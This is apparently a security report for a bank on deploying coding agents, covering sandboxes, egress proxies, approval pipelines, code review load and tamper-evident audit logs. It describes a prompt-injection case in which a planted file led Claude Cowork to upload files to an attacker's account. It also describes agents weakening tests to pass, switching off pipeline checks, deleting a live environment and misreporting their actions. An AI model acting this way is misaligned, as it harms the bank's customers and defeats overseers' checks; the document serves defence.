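For their study of coding agents' source code, Barbaste and colleagues chose eleven systems that differ in design, maturity and market position. Four come from large model suppliers: Claude Code, Codex, Google's Gemini CLI and Mistral Vibe. The other seven are open-source projects that work with models from several suppliers. They examined versions from July 2026, except for Claude Code, for which they used a copy of the source code that circulated in March.

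Barbaste and colleagues found very different amounts of isolation:

| Isolation in the program | Systems |
|---|---|
| Built-in sandbox for macOS, Linux and Windows | Codex, Gemini CLI |
| Optional operating-system sandbox | Claude Code |
| Containers or other separate environments that the user can choose | OpenHands, Mini-SWE-Agent, Hermes |
| None built in | Mistral Vibe, Aider, Pi, OpenCode, OpenClaw |

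In an earlier edition of the study, the only two systems with a sandbox for several operating systems were also the two largest, so size was a possible explanation. According to the new edition, size does not explain the difference, because Hermes and OpenCode are also very large and have no operating-system sandbox of their own. Hermes can run its commands in a container or on a remote machine, while OpenCode relies on permission rules.

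Pi's developers deliberately left out a sandbox, arguing that a partial one inside the program "would be easy to misunderstand as a security boundary". Their concern is reasonable, since Claude Code's file-reading tool ignores its sandbox's file rules. But Pi's built-in tools run without user approval and with all the user's permissions, so a bank would have to provide its own container or VM.

The study describes how each system is built but does not test whether an attacker could break out of it. It also covers more about what a program can do than about what happens when a developer installs and runs it.

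### Defaults and central settings

Leading tools differ in whether their sandbox is on by default. Codex's sandbox is on. According to Cursor's *Terminal*, the Cursor editor's is too, and the agent's commands run automatically but stay confined to the workspace. GitHub (2026) released a sandbox for Copilot as a public preview in June, but developers have to enable it. GitHub says local sandboxing is also off in the separate Copilot app unless the organisation's settings require it.

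| Tool | Sandbox at first start | Main limits when the sandbox is on |
|---|---|---|
| Codex on a laptop | On | Commands write only to the workspace, cannot change git's internal files and have no network access |
| Cursor | On | Commands stay in the workspace; the sandbox blocks unauthorised files and connections |
| Claude Code | Off | Commands write to the project and a temporary folder but can read most of the disk; new hosts need approval |
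| Copilot CLI | Off | Commands write to the current folder, temporary folders and git's internal files |

These defaults are from 2026, and any update could change them. Developers can also change many of them, so the bank should set them centrally. For Claude Code, Anthropic recommends using three settings together. The first turns the sandbox on. The second stops the program from starting if the sandbox is unavailable, because it would otherwise run commands without one. The third stops the agent from retrying a blocked command outside the sandbox.

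The last setting matters because when a developer tells Claude Code not to ask again about a command, that approval also covers retrying the command outside the sandbox.

Even with central settings, developers can exclude particular commands from the sandbox in their own settings, and Anthropic provides no central way to prevent this. The sandbox does not work directly on Windows, so Windows users need a Linux environment on the laptop, a container or a VM. If the bank wants a boundary that developers cannot widen, it can run the agent on a machine they do not administer and block the agent everywhere else.

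Reviewers can test the sandbox by asking the agent to write a harmless file outside the project. They should not type the command into Claude Code themselves, because commands typed there by a person usually run outside the sandbox and so wouldn't show whether the agent is restricted. They should repeat the test after updates and check whether a developer can still use the Codex option that removes the sandbox and all approval prompts.

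### Fewer permission prompts

Anthropic reports that permission prompts in Claude Code fell by 84 per cent after it added a sandbox. They fell because the agent no longer needs permission for commands that cannot reach outside the sandbox.

This figure measures interruptions, not security. A sandbox with loose rules could reduce prompts just as much and still leave the deployment key readable. Fewer prompts still help a security review, because a developer who sees 16 prompts has more time to read each one. The reduction also gives the payments team a reason to want the sandbox, which is unusual for a security control.

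### Sandlock's design and measured cost

Wang and Zheng built Sandlock, an open-source Linux sandbox for agents that run dozens of short commands a minute. It doesn't need administrator rights, which bank developers often lack.

Sandlock has the kernel enforce rules that are known in advance, such as which folders a command may read. Decisions that depend on what the command does, such as which host it tries to reach, go to a supervisor, a separate program that can refuse the request. If neither the kernel nor the supervisor can decide safely, Sandlock refuses the request.

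The supervisor can also tighten the rules during a run. For instance, it could let the payments agent's command reach the package mirror during installation, then withdraw network access when the tests start. Sandlock can keep file changes separate until the developer accepts or discards them. It can also split a job into stages with different access, so that the stage that reads a customer's ticket has no network connection. A planted instruction could still cause one stage to pass misleading text to the next.

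On one Linux workstation, Wang and Zheng found that Sandlock added about 5 milliseconds to the start of a command. A trivial command took about 6 milliseconds in total with Sandlock and roughly 44 times as long with Docker. Over 200 commands, that is a little over one second with Sandlock and 53 seconds with Docker. The comparison assumes a new container for every command. If the bank kept one container open for the whole repair, the container would start only once and the bank would hardly notice the difference.

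Sandlock also had almost no effect on a busy program. Redis, a widely used database, handled about 75,200 write requests a second inside it and 75,500 without it, a difference within the normal variation between runs. In Docker, Redis ran at about 76 per cent of its normal speed. Sandlock slows network traffic when the supervisor has to check each message. A short exchange took 55 microseconds instead of 20, but the added delay is negligible compared with a call to a hosted model, which takes at least a tenth of a second.

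The evidence on security is thinner. Sandlock passed all ten of its creators' checks, such as refusing to read a forbidden folder or connect to an unapproved host, but these were ordinary requests and none was an attempt to break out. Wang and Zheng say Sandlock is not meant to defend against kernel flaws, and they recommend a microVM when hostile users share a machine. Sandlock also requires Linux kernel 6.12 or later, so a bank whose developers use Windows or macOS could run it only inside a Linux VM or on a server.

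### How data left through an approved address

Egress controls usually allow traffic only to a list of approved addresses. Claude Cowork's list included Anthropic's own API, which the product needed to work. Anthropic describes how an outsider found a way to get files out through that API.

A malicious file in the user's shared folder contained hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's own Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the folder and used the key to upload them to the attacker's account. The VM worked as intended, and so did the proxy, which allowed the upload because Anthropic's address was on its list of permitted destinations.

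Anthropic had thought of the list as a set of safe destinations, but approving an address allows every function there, and the functions at this address included uploads to any customer's account. Other shared services have the same problem, including cloud storage when a provider's customers share an address. If the bank approved the public address of its code-hosting service, an agent with a stranger's token could copy the payments code into the stranger's repository.

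Anthropic closed the gap by giving each Cowork VM its own session token. A proxy inside the VM now rejects any request to Anthropic's API that carries a different credential, so an upload with the attacker's key fails even though the API's address is still allowed. The proxy has to be inside the VM because Anthropic's servers cannot distinguish Cowork's requests from those of other programs.

A bank could restrict access to its code-hosting service with a proxy that accepts only the task's own short-lived token. The proxy would have to decrypt the traffic to see the token. Claude Code's built-in proxy does not decrypt traffic by default and relies on the host name that the command supplies, so Anthropic warns that code in the sandbox may be able to reach a host that is not on the list of allowed hosts.

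Checking the credential does not make every function safe. If the session's own account could create a public repository, the agent could still publish the code there. The token therefore needs narrow permissions, and the proxy can restrict the type of request. For example, Sandlock's rules can allow downloads from a package mirror and refuse uploads. Even a download request can carry a little data in its web address, so the bank still has to consider who runs the server.

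A proxy that Anthropic wrote itself failed, while the hypervisor, gVisor and the kernel's filters held. Those components have been attacked and repaired for years. A bank that builds its own harness, as MUFG did, would do well to use established software for the boundary and focus most of its testing on the parts it wrote.

### Hosted, private and offline deployment

A bank can choose separately where the agent's commands run and where the model runs. In a supplier's cloud, both usually run outside the bank. Anthropic runs each hosted Claude Code session in its own VM and keeps the user's GitHub token in a separate proxy. According to Anthropic, the session can reach package registries and other approved domains by default. InfoQ's *Docker Cloud Sandboxes Provide a Consistent Sandbox Abstraction across Laptop and Cloud* (2026) reports that Docker also offers hosted microVMs for coding agents.

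If the payments team used a hosted session, the agent could not reach the credentials on the laptop, but the supplier would receive a copy of the repository. The agent also could not normally reach a test database on the bank's internal network, so the team would have to create a test database in the hosted workspace.

The bank could instead run the commands on its own servers or in its own cloud account. Anthropic offers this option for Claude Code in public beta on its Team and Enterprise plans. Anthropic's *Run Claude Code sessions on your own compute* recommends the hosted service to most enterprises and tells those that choose their own infrastructure to assign engineers to maintain it.

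Some code still leaves the bank even when the agent's commands run inside it. Anthropic's *Self-hosted sandboxes*, which describes a similar service for other agents, explains that the inputs and outputs of the agent's tools still go to Anthropic, where the model runs. A private deployment can also put an agent closer to valuable systems. A badly configured server inside the bank's network might reach the live payments database, which a VM at the supplier could not. Anthropic therefore tells operators to lock down the servers before connecting real systems, and notes that the servers run code for everyone allowed to start a session.

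With an offline installation, the bank downloads a model, runs it on its own hardware and blocks traffic to the internet. This is the strongest option for confidentiality because no prompt or file has to reach a supplier. However, the bank has to operate and update the model itself, and the attack figures for one model, such as Claude Opus 4.7, would not apply to a different one.

| Deployment | Where commands run | Where the model runs | What the supplier receives | What could still go wrong in the payments repair |
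|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier's cloud | Supplier's VM or container | Supplier's servers | A repository copy, prompts and command output | The agent misuses its repository token or leaks code through an approved address |
| Bank's own cloud account or servers | Inside the bank's environment | Usually the supplier's servers | Prompts, the files the agent reads and command output | The agent reaches internal systems that the bank forgot to block |
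| Offline | Inside the bank | The bank's hardware | Nothing, if the bank blocks all outside traffic | The agent damages code or data, or misuses any credential it can reach |

Running the model in-house protects confidentiality, but it does not limit the agent's actions. An offline agent could still follow an instruction hidden in a ticket, weaken a test until it passes, or delete a database. If it could read the deployment key, it could release faulty payment code without internet access. A local model also does not stop the agent's commands from contacting an outside address. Only the egress control does that, so a bank that runs the model itself but leaves the network open could still leak its cloud credentials.

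An offline bank also needs a harness that works with its chosen model. The seven open-source systems in the study by Barbaste and colleagues are the obvious candidates because they are not tied to one supplier. However, four of them have no built-in sandbox. Pi, one of the four, can add one through an extension. For the other three, the bank would have to set up a container or VM for the agent before the first test run.

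## Human approval and the route from code to production

A sandbox can keep the payments agent away from the deployment key, but a repair that the agent writes inside it may still be wrong. Organisations therefore ask people to approve an agent's work at two points. The developer approves individual commands while the agent is working, such as one that downloads a package. A colleague then approves the whole change before it goes live.

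Approving individual commands and reviewing the whole change prevent different harms. Approving commands can stop credential theft that a review of the finished code would miss. Reviewing the whole change protects customers from faulty software. The developer can't do that one command at a time, because twenty edits that each look sensible can still add up to a bad fix.

### What a 93 per cent approval rate shows

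Claude Code's users approved roughly 93 per cent of its permission prompts. Anthropic reports that they began paying less attention within weeks, a decline it calls approval fatigue.

The approval rate alone does not show how careful those users were. Suppose they answered 1,000 prompts, approving 930 and refusing 70, and that 20 of the requests were dangerous. They could have refused all 20 along with 50 harmless ones, or approved all 20 and refused 70 harmless ones. The rate would prove that dangerous commands got through only if more than 70 of the requests were dangerous, and Anthropic gives no estimate of how many were.

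The figure does mean that users approve about 13 requests for every one they reject, which is poor practice for noticing the exception. Airports have a similar problem with X-ray screening, and some insert images of fake weapons into the scans to keep staff alert and measure how many they catch. A bank could have its harness occasionally request something harmless that breaks the team's rules, such as opening a dummy credential file. If developers approved 8 of 20 such requests, security staff would have a 40% miss rate for their own team, which is more useful than an approval rate.

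Anthropic also found that experienced users let the agent proceed automatically about twice as often as new users, but interrupted it more often while it worked. Interrupting can work when an agent spends ten minutes rewriting the wrong file, but a command that sends out a credential finishes before anyone can stop it. A sandbox can remove most approval prompts, so the bank can keep the rest for commands that a developer might refuse.

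### The payments repair, from branch to production

After the agent's repair passes the test on its own branch, the change still has to go through eight steps. The agent can help with several of them, but people and other systems have to control the result.

| Step | What happens to the repair | What the agent may do | What the agent must not do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed change | The agent's branch becomes a change request | Write the code and describe it | Edit files outside the task |
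| Automated tests | The build service runs the full test suite | Run tests beforehand and suggest new ones | Delete, skip or weaken a test without a person's agreement |
| Security scan | A scanner looks for passwords, known flaws and risky code | Fix what the scanner finds | Dismiss a warning or edit the scanner's rules |
| Independent review | A second developer reads every changed file | Answer the reviewer's questions | Approve the change or choose the reviewer |
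| Protected merge | The code-hosting service checks that the tests, scan and approval all apply to the latest version | Nothing | Merge, or change the merge rule |
| Signed build | The build service turns the merged code into a release and signs it | Nothing | Use the signing key or edit the build instructions |
| Deployment approval | A release manager lets the new version go live | Draft the release notes | Approve or start a deployment |
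| Rollback | The engineer on duty restores the previous version if payments start to fail | Help find the cause | Start or stop a rollback, or alter the stored versions |

An approval should lapse if the code changes afterwards. Otherwise the agent could add to its branch after the review, and the service would merge code that nobody had read.

Changes to tests need careful review because the agent's task is to make a test pass. The *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a non-profit group that publishes free security advice, describes agents that delete failing tests, weaken what a test checks or write tests that confirm the faulty behaviour. Suppose the payments test checks that a £40 refund on a £100 payment leaves exactly £60. An agent could rewrite it to check only that some balance remains, and the test would pass while customers still got the wrong refund. The build service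 can catch this by running the original test against the new code and flagging any change that removes tests or checks. Sometimes the original test is wrong, so someone who knows the refund rules has to decide whether to accept the change.

The pipeline (the instructions for the tests, scan and build) is often stored in the same repository as the code. Many build services use the version on the branch they are testing, so an agent that can edit its branch may be able to switch off the checks on its own work. The bank can prevent this by making the build service use the pipeline from the protected main branch and requiring a security engineer to approve any change to it. OWASP recommends required reviewers for deployment scripts too, and for the instruction files that steer agents in later sessions. If the test fails because the pipeline is out of date, a person can update it in a separate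 change.

According to OWASP, reviews of agents' work most often fail because reviewers look for the change they expect and miss edits outside the requested task. OWASP gives no data for this, but as a precaution the code-hosting service can easily list every unexpectedly changed file at the top of the change request.

Rollback restores the old software but does not reverse what the new software did. If a faulty version paid 300 refunds twice, the bank would still have to recover the money. It could reduce that risk by releasing the repair to a small share of transactions first and checking that the refunds add up.

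### Author and approver when agents do the work

In ordinary change control, the author of a change is the person who made it, and the approver is someone else with the knowledge and authority to refuse it. An agent can be neither, because the bank cannot hold it responsible. When the payments developer asks an agent to repair the test, the developer is the author, much as someone who uses a compiler is still the author of the program. If a second agent reviews the repair at the developer's request, that review is part of the author's own checking, so the change still has no approver.

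If the agent opens the change request under its own identity, the request and the approval come from different accounts, so the merge rule may let a developer approve a repair they requested. The bank has to record who started each task and bar that person from approving the result. A reviewer who asks the agent to rewrite part of the repair also becomes an author, so a third person must approve the change.

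According to PYMNTS, Deutsche Bank holds its developers responsible for the code they commit, which would include code written by AI. The volunteers who build Debian, a widely used Linux operating system, voted for a similar policy. Smith (2026) reports in *Debian's AI Vote Bets on Accountability Instead of a Ban* that they rejected an outright ban on AI-generated code, kept disclosure of AI use voluntary and made contributors accountable for reviewing and testing what they submit.

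Voluntary disclosure suits a project that can't check which tools its volunteers use at home. A bank manages its developers' machines, and it needs to know which changes came from an agent in case it later finds that one model keeps making the same mistake.

Holding developers accountable for the code an agent writes gives them a reason to read it, but no extra time. Managers who set the pace of work therefore share the responsibility.

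### Whether a second model is independent

A second model can still catch mistakes before a person looks at the change, and it helps most when it shares little with the first. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) describes how a model that reviews its own work in the same session tends to approve it, because the earlier conversation anchors its judgement. A fresh session given only the finished work produced better results than another review in the original session.

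Different models also make some of the same mistakes. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) cites an analysis of more than 350 language models, largely on multiple-choice tests. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time. With four options, models that picked wrong answers at random would agree only a third of the time. Larger and more accurate models had more closely correlated errors, so buying two of the best models may not give a bank two independent reviews. Code review differs from answering multiple-choice questions, though, and the overlap could be smaller there.

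*What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) cites a more direct test by Mahmud, in which 12 current models reviewed matched pairs of correct and faulty hardware designs. All but one of the models missed at most 3.5 per cent of the faulty designs, but they rejected between 2 and 59 per cent of the correct ones. If 5 of every 100 changes at the bank were faulty, a model with rejection rates in that range would wrongly stop between about 2 and 56 of the 95 good changes. Developers would soon learn to override a model at the high end of that range.

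These results support having a second model review code before the human reviewer does, once the bank has measured the model's false alarms on its own code, but they do not support letting the model give the required approval. The model that writes the code and the one that reviews it may read the same ticket, so one instruction planted there could mislead both. OWASP also advises against accepting an AI's approval in place of a person's, and warns that attackers can target a review agent that has access to the pipeline's secrets. The bank should run its reviewing model without access to those secrets and with instructions that the payments developer cannot edit.

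### More changes than people can read

APRA found that the volume and speed of AI-assisted software development were straining change and release controls at the firms it examined. Many of their internal audit and risk teams also lacked the skills to assess AI-assisted code generation. APRA gives no figures, but research on software companies shows how the strain can develop.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized business software company whose technology chief set a goal in June 2025 of doubling merged changes per engineer. The data covered 802 developers and 196,212 change requests between January 2024 and April 2026. The number of change requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled.

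The company coped mainly by letting AI do more of the reviewing. The share of changes that AI reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 per cent, while the share that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent. The share on which a person left a written comment fell from about 39 to 21 per cent. Because the total number of changes had tripled, people were commenting on roughly two-thirds more changes than before, but the number without a human comment had roughly quadrupled.

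Those figures do not prove that reviewers became careless, because a reviewer may read a good change carefully and approve it without comment. Almost a third of changes had no human review, which is more worrying. Even Deutsche Bank's rule against deploying AI-generated code without review might allow this, because Reeves does not specify that a person must do the reviewing. A bank that copies the rule should add that requirement.

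Researchers disagree about how much extra review effort AI-written changes take. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers went through 11.8 per cent more rounds on AI-generated code than on human-written code. A study by He and colleagues found no difference in the number of rounds, but AI-written changes took about 20 per cent longer to go from first human review to merge. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) reports that studies have reached opposite results on review effort from the same dataset, depending on which agents and repositories they included. The payments team would learn more from timing its own reviews than from these studies.

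More changes can also make the software less stable. *DORA 2025* (Harvey, 2025) summarises surveys by Google's DORA research programme (unrelated to the EU act of the same name), which found that AI increases the amount of software teams deliver but often makes it less stable. Google Cloud (2025) adds that this happens when teams lack strong automated tests, mature version control and fast feedback, so the bank should improve its tests before it lets agents propose more changes.

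He and colleagues advise organisations to set targets for review as well as output, and to decide in advance which changes may be merged without human review. The payments team could cap the number of open agent changes at what its reviewers can read in a week. It might let corrections to internal documentation skip human review but require it for repairs to refund code.

### Defects in AI-written code

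Studies so far have not found a general increase in faults reaching users, though there should be one if fewer people read the code. At the company He and colleagues studied, the share of changes that undid earlier ones fell slightly as AI use grew.

Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, compared 33,596 change requests by five commercial agents with 4,027 by people, from 2,807 public GitHub repositories between December 2024 and July 2025. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) compared individual commits, the saved edits that make up a change. The table shows how often developers reverted (undid) the work in each study.

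| Study and agent | Agent's work reverted | People's work reverted |
|---|---|---|
| Kraishan: OpenAI Codex | 6.1% | 11.5% |
| Kraishan: Claude Code | 10.5% | 11.5% |
| Kraishan: Cursor | 11.4% | 11.5% |
| Kraishan: GitHub Copilot | 12.5% | 11.5% |
| Kraishan: Devin | 14.5% | 11.5% |
| *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*: Claude Code | 1.1% | 1.6% |
| *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*: OpenHands | 1.38% | 1.03% |
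| *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*: Aider | 0.17% | 0.90% |

In Kraishan's data, only Codex and Devin had revert rates that differed from people's by more than chance could explain. Kraishan's rates are much higher than those in the other study, partly because they cover whole change requests. Kraishan also counted any reverting edit to a change's main file within 90 days, so some may have undone other work.

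Kraishan then searched the new code for patterns that often indicate a security weakness, such as a password written in the code. These appeared in 2.9 per cent of the agents' changes and 4.6 per cent of people's. Claude Code's rate was 9.5 per cent, but its typical change was also larger, at 495 lines compared with 52 for people. Kraishan did not check whether an attacker could exploit the code that matched these patterns.

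*Beyond Bug Fixes* (2026) is closer to the payments team's task. It examined 1,210 merged bug fixes written by agents and found that a merge was not a reliable sign of good code. Larger changes introduced more problems, and most of the apparent differences between agents disappeared after the researchers adjusted for size. The bank could therefore ask for small repairs, which are also easier to review, and send back any longer than, say, 200 lines.

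All this evidence has limits for a bank. People choose which tasks to give an agent and may keep the hard ones. Kraishan's agents date from 2025, and most of the code came from public projects. Revert counts also include only the faults that somebody noticed, and a rounding error in a payment system might go unnoticed for months.

### The Kiro disruption at AWS

In December 2025 an AWS service went down after engineers let Kiro, the company's own coding agent, make changes to it. The disruption lasted 13 hours. The Financial Times reported the story from four unnamed sources, and Techzine's *AI tools AWS cause hours of disruption to cloud systems* summarises its account. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", meaning the systems the service ran on. Employees told the newspaper that AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the engineer and gave them the same permissions. The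 engineers did not need a second person's approval, which AWS normally requires.

Amazon rejected this account in a public reply. It blamed user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and argued that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. Amazon said the event affected only Cost Explorer, which helps customers track their spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer contacted the company about it. Techzine reports that Amazon also said Kiro asks for authorisation by default and the engineer had broader permissions than expected.

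The newspaper described a second AI-related outage. Amazon called the claim that this outage had affected AWS "entirely false", and a spokesperson told GeekWire that it happened elsewhere in Amazon.

The two accounts of the December incident differ more on blame than on what happened. If the newspaper's sources are right, an agent should not be able to act alone just because an engineer can, and any command that deletes part of a live system should need a second person's approval. If Amazon is right, the first remedy is to narrow access so that neither the engineer nor the agent can delete the environment. Amazon also made peer review mandatory for production access, which is more than its explanation would require.

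Kiro's default request for authorisation would not replace that review. The request goes to the engineer who set the task, so engineers would be approving their own work.

A merge rule would not have helped either, because an agent can delete a live environment without merging any code. The bank's eight steps protect the payment system only if there is no other way to change it. Many organisations keep an emergency route that lets an engineer repair a live fault first and get approval afterwards. The bank should reserve this route for people, because an agent with an engineer's emergency rights could also act without a second person's approval.

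Amazon's retail business later faced a similar dispute. Its website had four serious incidents in one week, including a six-hour outage, according to Fortune (2026). *'Proceed with caution'* (Rogelberg, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that senior engineers would have to approve AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues. Amazon denied introducing such a requirement. It said that only one incident involved an AI tool and none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that the tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki.

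An approval rule for AI-written code would not have covered that incident. The bank should base the level of approval on what a change could do to the live system. A developer who follows an agent's advice by hand would then need the same approval as an agent that writes the change itself.

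## Audit records of what an agent did

Suppose the payments agent's repair passes every check and goes live, and three months later customers complain that their refunds are wrong. An internal auditor then has to find out who asked for the repair, which agent and model made it, and what authority the agent had. The auditor also needs to know what the agent read, ran and changed, who approved the result, and what happened after it went live.

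An auditor cannot answer these questions from a log that lists everything under the developer's name. If the agent runs under the developer's account, the laptop, the code-hosting service and the cloud provider all record the developer as the person who acted. An edit that the developer typed looks the same as one that the agent made because of a sentence in a customer's ticket. A developer who made a mistake could also blame the agent, and the auditor could not check.

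Such logs can also delay the discovery of an attack, because an attacker who works through a trusted agent leaves records that look legitimate. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of two proprietary agent systems. Existing monitoring missed malicious activity because the activity came from trusted internal services, and the systems did not always log the agents' internal steps.

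### A record of one action

The bank can avoid this confusion by giving the agent its own identity and recording each action separately. The table shows an invented record of the payments agent saving its repair to a branch.

| Field | Example | What it tells the auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 14 May, 10:42:07 UTC | When the action happened |
| User | Payments developer, staff number 4471 | Who asked for the work |
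| Agent identity | payments-test-agent-03 | Which agent acted |
| Session | S-20931 | Which other actions belong to the same work |
| Model version | The exact version that the supplier's server reported | Which model proposed the action |
| Task | Ticket 8812: repair the refund test | What the agent was supposed to do |
| Grant | G-557: read the repository, edit one branch, use the test database until 12:00 | What authority it had |
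| Command | Save one changed file to the branch | What it ran |
| File hashes | Refund code: 3b1f… before, 9c40… after | What it changed |
| Result | Succeeded; commit 7e2a… | What the action produced |
| Approver | Rule 7 of the agent's policy, version 14; no person asked | Who or what allowed it |

A hash is a short value that a program computes from a piece of data. Changing one character of a file changes its hash, and with a modern hash function nobody knows a practical way to create another file with the same hash. The record can therefore identify the exact version of the refund code without containing any of it. The bank needs similar records for the tickets and files the agent read, because without them the auditor can't tell whether a planted instruction reached the model.

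The approver field has to show whether a person or a rule approved the action. Anthropic's *Monitoring usage* explains that after a developer tells Claude Code not to ask again about a command, the log lists "config" as the source of later approvals. The same label covers the company's central policy and the developer's own settings, and the event doesn't show which applied. An auditor would have to find out what both contained on the day of the approval, so a bank that keeps its own record should include the exact rule and its version in it.

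### From the commit to the live system

The commit number in the record lets the auditor connect the agent's work to the software that customers used. The change request lists the commit and the colleague who approved it. The build service records which commit it used and the hash of the finished release, and the deployment record contains that hash, the time of deployment and the release manager's name. The auditor can trace a wrong refund to the release that was live, then to the commit, the agent's session and the ticket. Some code-hosting services create a new commit when they merge a change, so the bank has to keep both commit numbers.

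GitHub has built part of this trail into its hosted agent. GitHub's *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs* (2026) explains that each of the agent's commits names Copilot as the author and the person who set the task as co-author. The commit message also links to the session's logs. Anthropic's Claude Code can export the commit number, but only if customers switch on detailed tool logging.

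### How a hash chain reveals tampering

Someone who wanted to hide a mistake could edit these records afterwards. A hash chain makes such edits detectable by including the previous record's hash in the next one:

h_i = H(h_(i-1) || r_i)

Here r_i is record number i, H is the hash function, and || joins two pieces of data. The chain begins with a fixed value, h_0. Each hash depends on every record before it.

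Suppose r_1 records the agent reading the ticket, r_2 records its edit to the refund code, and r_3 records the commit. If someone later changes r_2 to name a different file, the hash the auditor recomputes from h_1 and the altered record won't match the stored h_2. Because this is the first mismatch, the auditor knows to look at the second record.

An intruder who can rewrite the whole log could recompute h_2 and h_3 after making the change, because the hash function is public. Deleting the end of the log is even easier. If the intruder removes r_3 and h_3, the two remaining records still form a valid chain, with no sign of a third.

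The bank can detect both with an outside anchor, which is a copy of the latest hash and the number of records, kept on a system that the log's administrators cannot change. For example, the logging system could send the hash and count every minute to a server run by internal audit. If the anchor's count is three and the log contains two records, one is missing. An intruder could still delete records made since the last anchor without detection, so shorter intervals leave fewer records exposed.

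| Tampering | Hash chain alone | With an outside anchor |
|---|---|---|
| Someone changes an old record | Detected | Detected |
| Someone changes an old record and recomputes all later hashes | Not detected | Detected if an anchor covers that record |
| Someone deletes the newest records | Not detected | Detected up to the last anchor |
| Someone writes a false record in the first place | Not detected | Not detected |

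### Keeping the agent away from its own log

The last row is the main reason an agent must not be able to write to its own log. The chain would protect a false entry just as well as a true one. An agent with write access could also delete recent entries with no intent to deceive, for example to free space on a full disk. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend giving agents no write access to logs and holding any request to delete logs until a person approves it.

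In the payments team's case, the harness should send each record to a collector on another machine, using a credential that can add records but not change or delete them. The agent's commands should not be able to read that credential. Anthropic designed Claude Code so that the commands it starts do not inherit the collector's address or credentials.

Logging can also fail because someone turns it off. A project's settings file can stop Claude Code from exporting events, so a malicious repository could turn off logging before the agent follows any instructions planted in it. Developers can also turn off the export in their own settings. The bank can prevent both by enforcing the export setting centrally, and it should test this with a project that tries to override it.

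The agencies also recommend using several independent monitoring systems to check agents' reports and system logs against each other. The payments team's egress proxy, test database and code-hosting service each keep their own logs. If the proxy lists a connection missing from the harness's log, a program may have run outside the harness's monitoring.

### Tracekit Box's signed decisions

*Tracekit Box* (Ghosh, 2026) describes an open-source system that combines isolation with protected records. Each job runs in its own microVM with no network card, and everything leaving the VM must pass through channels the host machine controls. A separate program, the signer, which the agent cannot reach, decides whether to allow each command the host starts in the VM, each outgoing connection and each file change the host copies back to the real project. The signer then digitally signs the record so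 that anyone can check that it has not changed since.

The record of a command contains the full command line, the folder it ran in and whether it succeeded. For a changed file, the signer records the path and hash. For a password or key, it records the name and the destination but never the value. The signer links a run's records in a hash chain and can have an outside witness countersign the log.

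The system stops work when it cannot keep proper records. If the signer stops responding, the host refuses every later command and connection. If the host cannot save a record that a reviewer would need, such as one showing that a secret was used, it shuts down the VM and tries to log the loss. A logging fault would therefore interrupt the payments team's repair, but that is better than an unrecorded change to payment software.

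All 13 of Ghosh's end-to-end checks passed in October 2026. In one, the signer rejected a command that would have shut it down. A demonstration run produced 102 signed records, including decisions on 7 commands and 39 connections, and a separate check confirmed that nobody had altered them.

Tests with malformed input found nine flaws, which Ghosh has fixed. The most serious could have sent a real credential to the wrong website while the record listed only the approved one. The record's signature would still have been valid, because signing protects a record from later changes but doesn't ensure that it is accurate.

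These tests used scripted attacks, and Ghosh has not yet tested a capable agent instructed to escape. In every published run, the signer shared a user account with the software that manages the VMs, so another program under that account could have forged records. A bank should run the signer under a separate account and put the witness on another machine.

Tracekit Box also does not record each step inside the VM. If the payments agent ran a script that started a hundred commands, the log would contain one decision and whatever those commands sent through the controlled channels. An auditor could see which hosts the agent contacted but not which files it read, so the bank would need the harness's log as well.

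### Why a model's explanation is weaker evidence

An auditor may also want to know why the agent changed the refund code. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* says traditional security logs mostly record what happened, such as a changed file or an attempted connection, so the security team has to work out the reason.

The model's explanation of its actions, whether given to the auditor on request or written as reasoning while it worked, can be plausible and wrong because the model generates it in the same way as the rest of its output. The explanation may omit the sentence in the ticket that influenced the edit, and a planted instruction could dictate what the agent tells the user. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that agents may misrepresent their actions. In the Replit case, the agent wrongly told its user that restoring the deleted database would not work.

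A harness records an agent's commands, and a database can record its deletions, whether or not the agent mentions them. These records can also contain errors, but the auditor can compare several of them. The agent's explanation is still useful for finding things to investigate, such as when it reports that it only ran tests but the log contains an edit.

The text a model received is usually better evidence of why it acted than the model's own explanation. If a ticket contained an instruction to change the refund rule, and the agent changed that rule two steps after reading the ticket, the instruction is the likely cause. The bank can check this only if it kept the ticket as it was that day. The bank may have no record of the model's reasoning, because Anthropic removes Claude's extended thinking from the requests and responses that Claude Code exports.

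### What the leading tools export

Leading tools can now send much of this information to a customer's own monitoring system. In July 2026 GitHub began streaming prompts, responses and tool calls from Copilot in editors, the terminal and the cloud, according to GitHub's *Copilot agent session streaming is now in public preview* (2026). GitHub's *Audit log events for agents* lists separate fields that mark the actor as an agent, identify its session and identify the person who started the work. Codex can export prompts, approval decisions, tool results and the network proxy's decisions. Anthropic's *Monitor Claude Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry* describes similar events for Claude Cowork.

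| Tool | Events a customer can export | How they identify who acted | Gap to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Prompts, model requests, tool calls, approvals and commits | The developer's own account and a session number | The text of prompts and commands is off by default |
| Claude Cowork | Prompts, tool calls, file access and approvals | Usually the user's account and email address | The text of prompts and tool inputs is off by default |
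| Codex | Prompts, approvals, tool results and network decisions | The user and model, in OpenAI's compliance logs | The compliance logs leave out use through an API key |
| GitHub Copilot | Prompts, responses and tool calls, plus actions on GitHub | Separate fields for the agent and the person | Session streaming is a preview for some enterprise customers |

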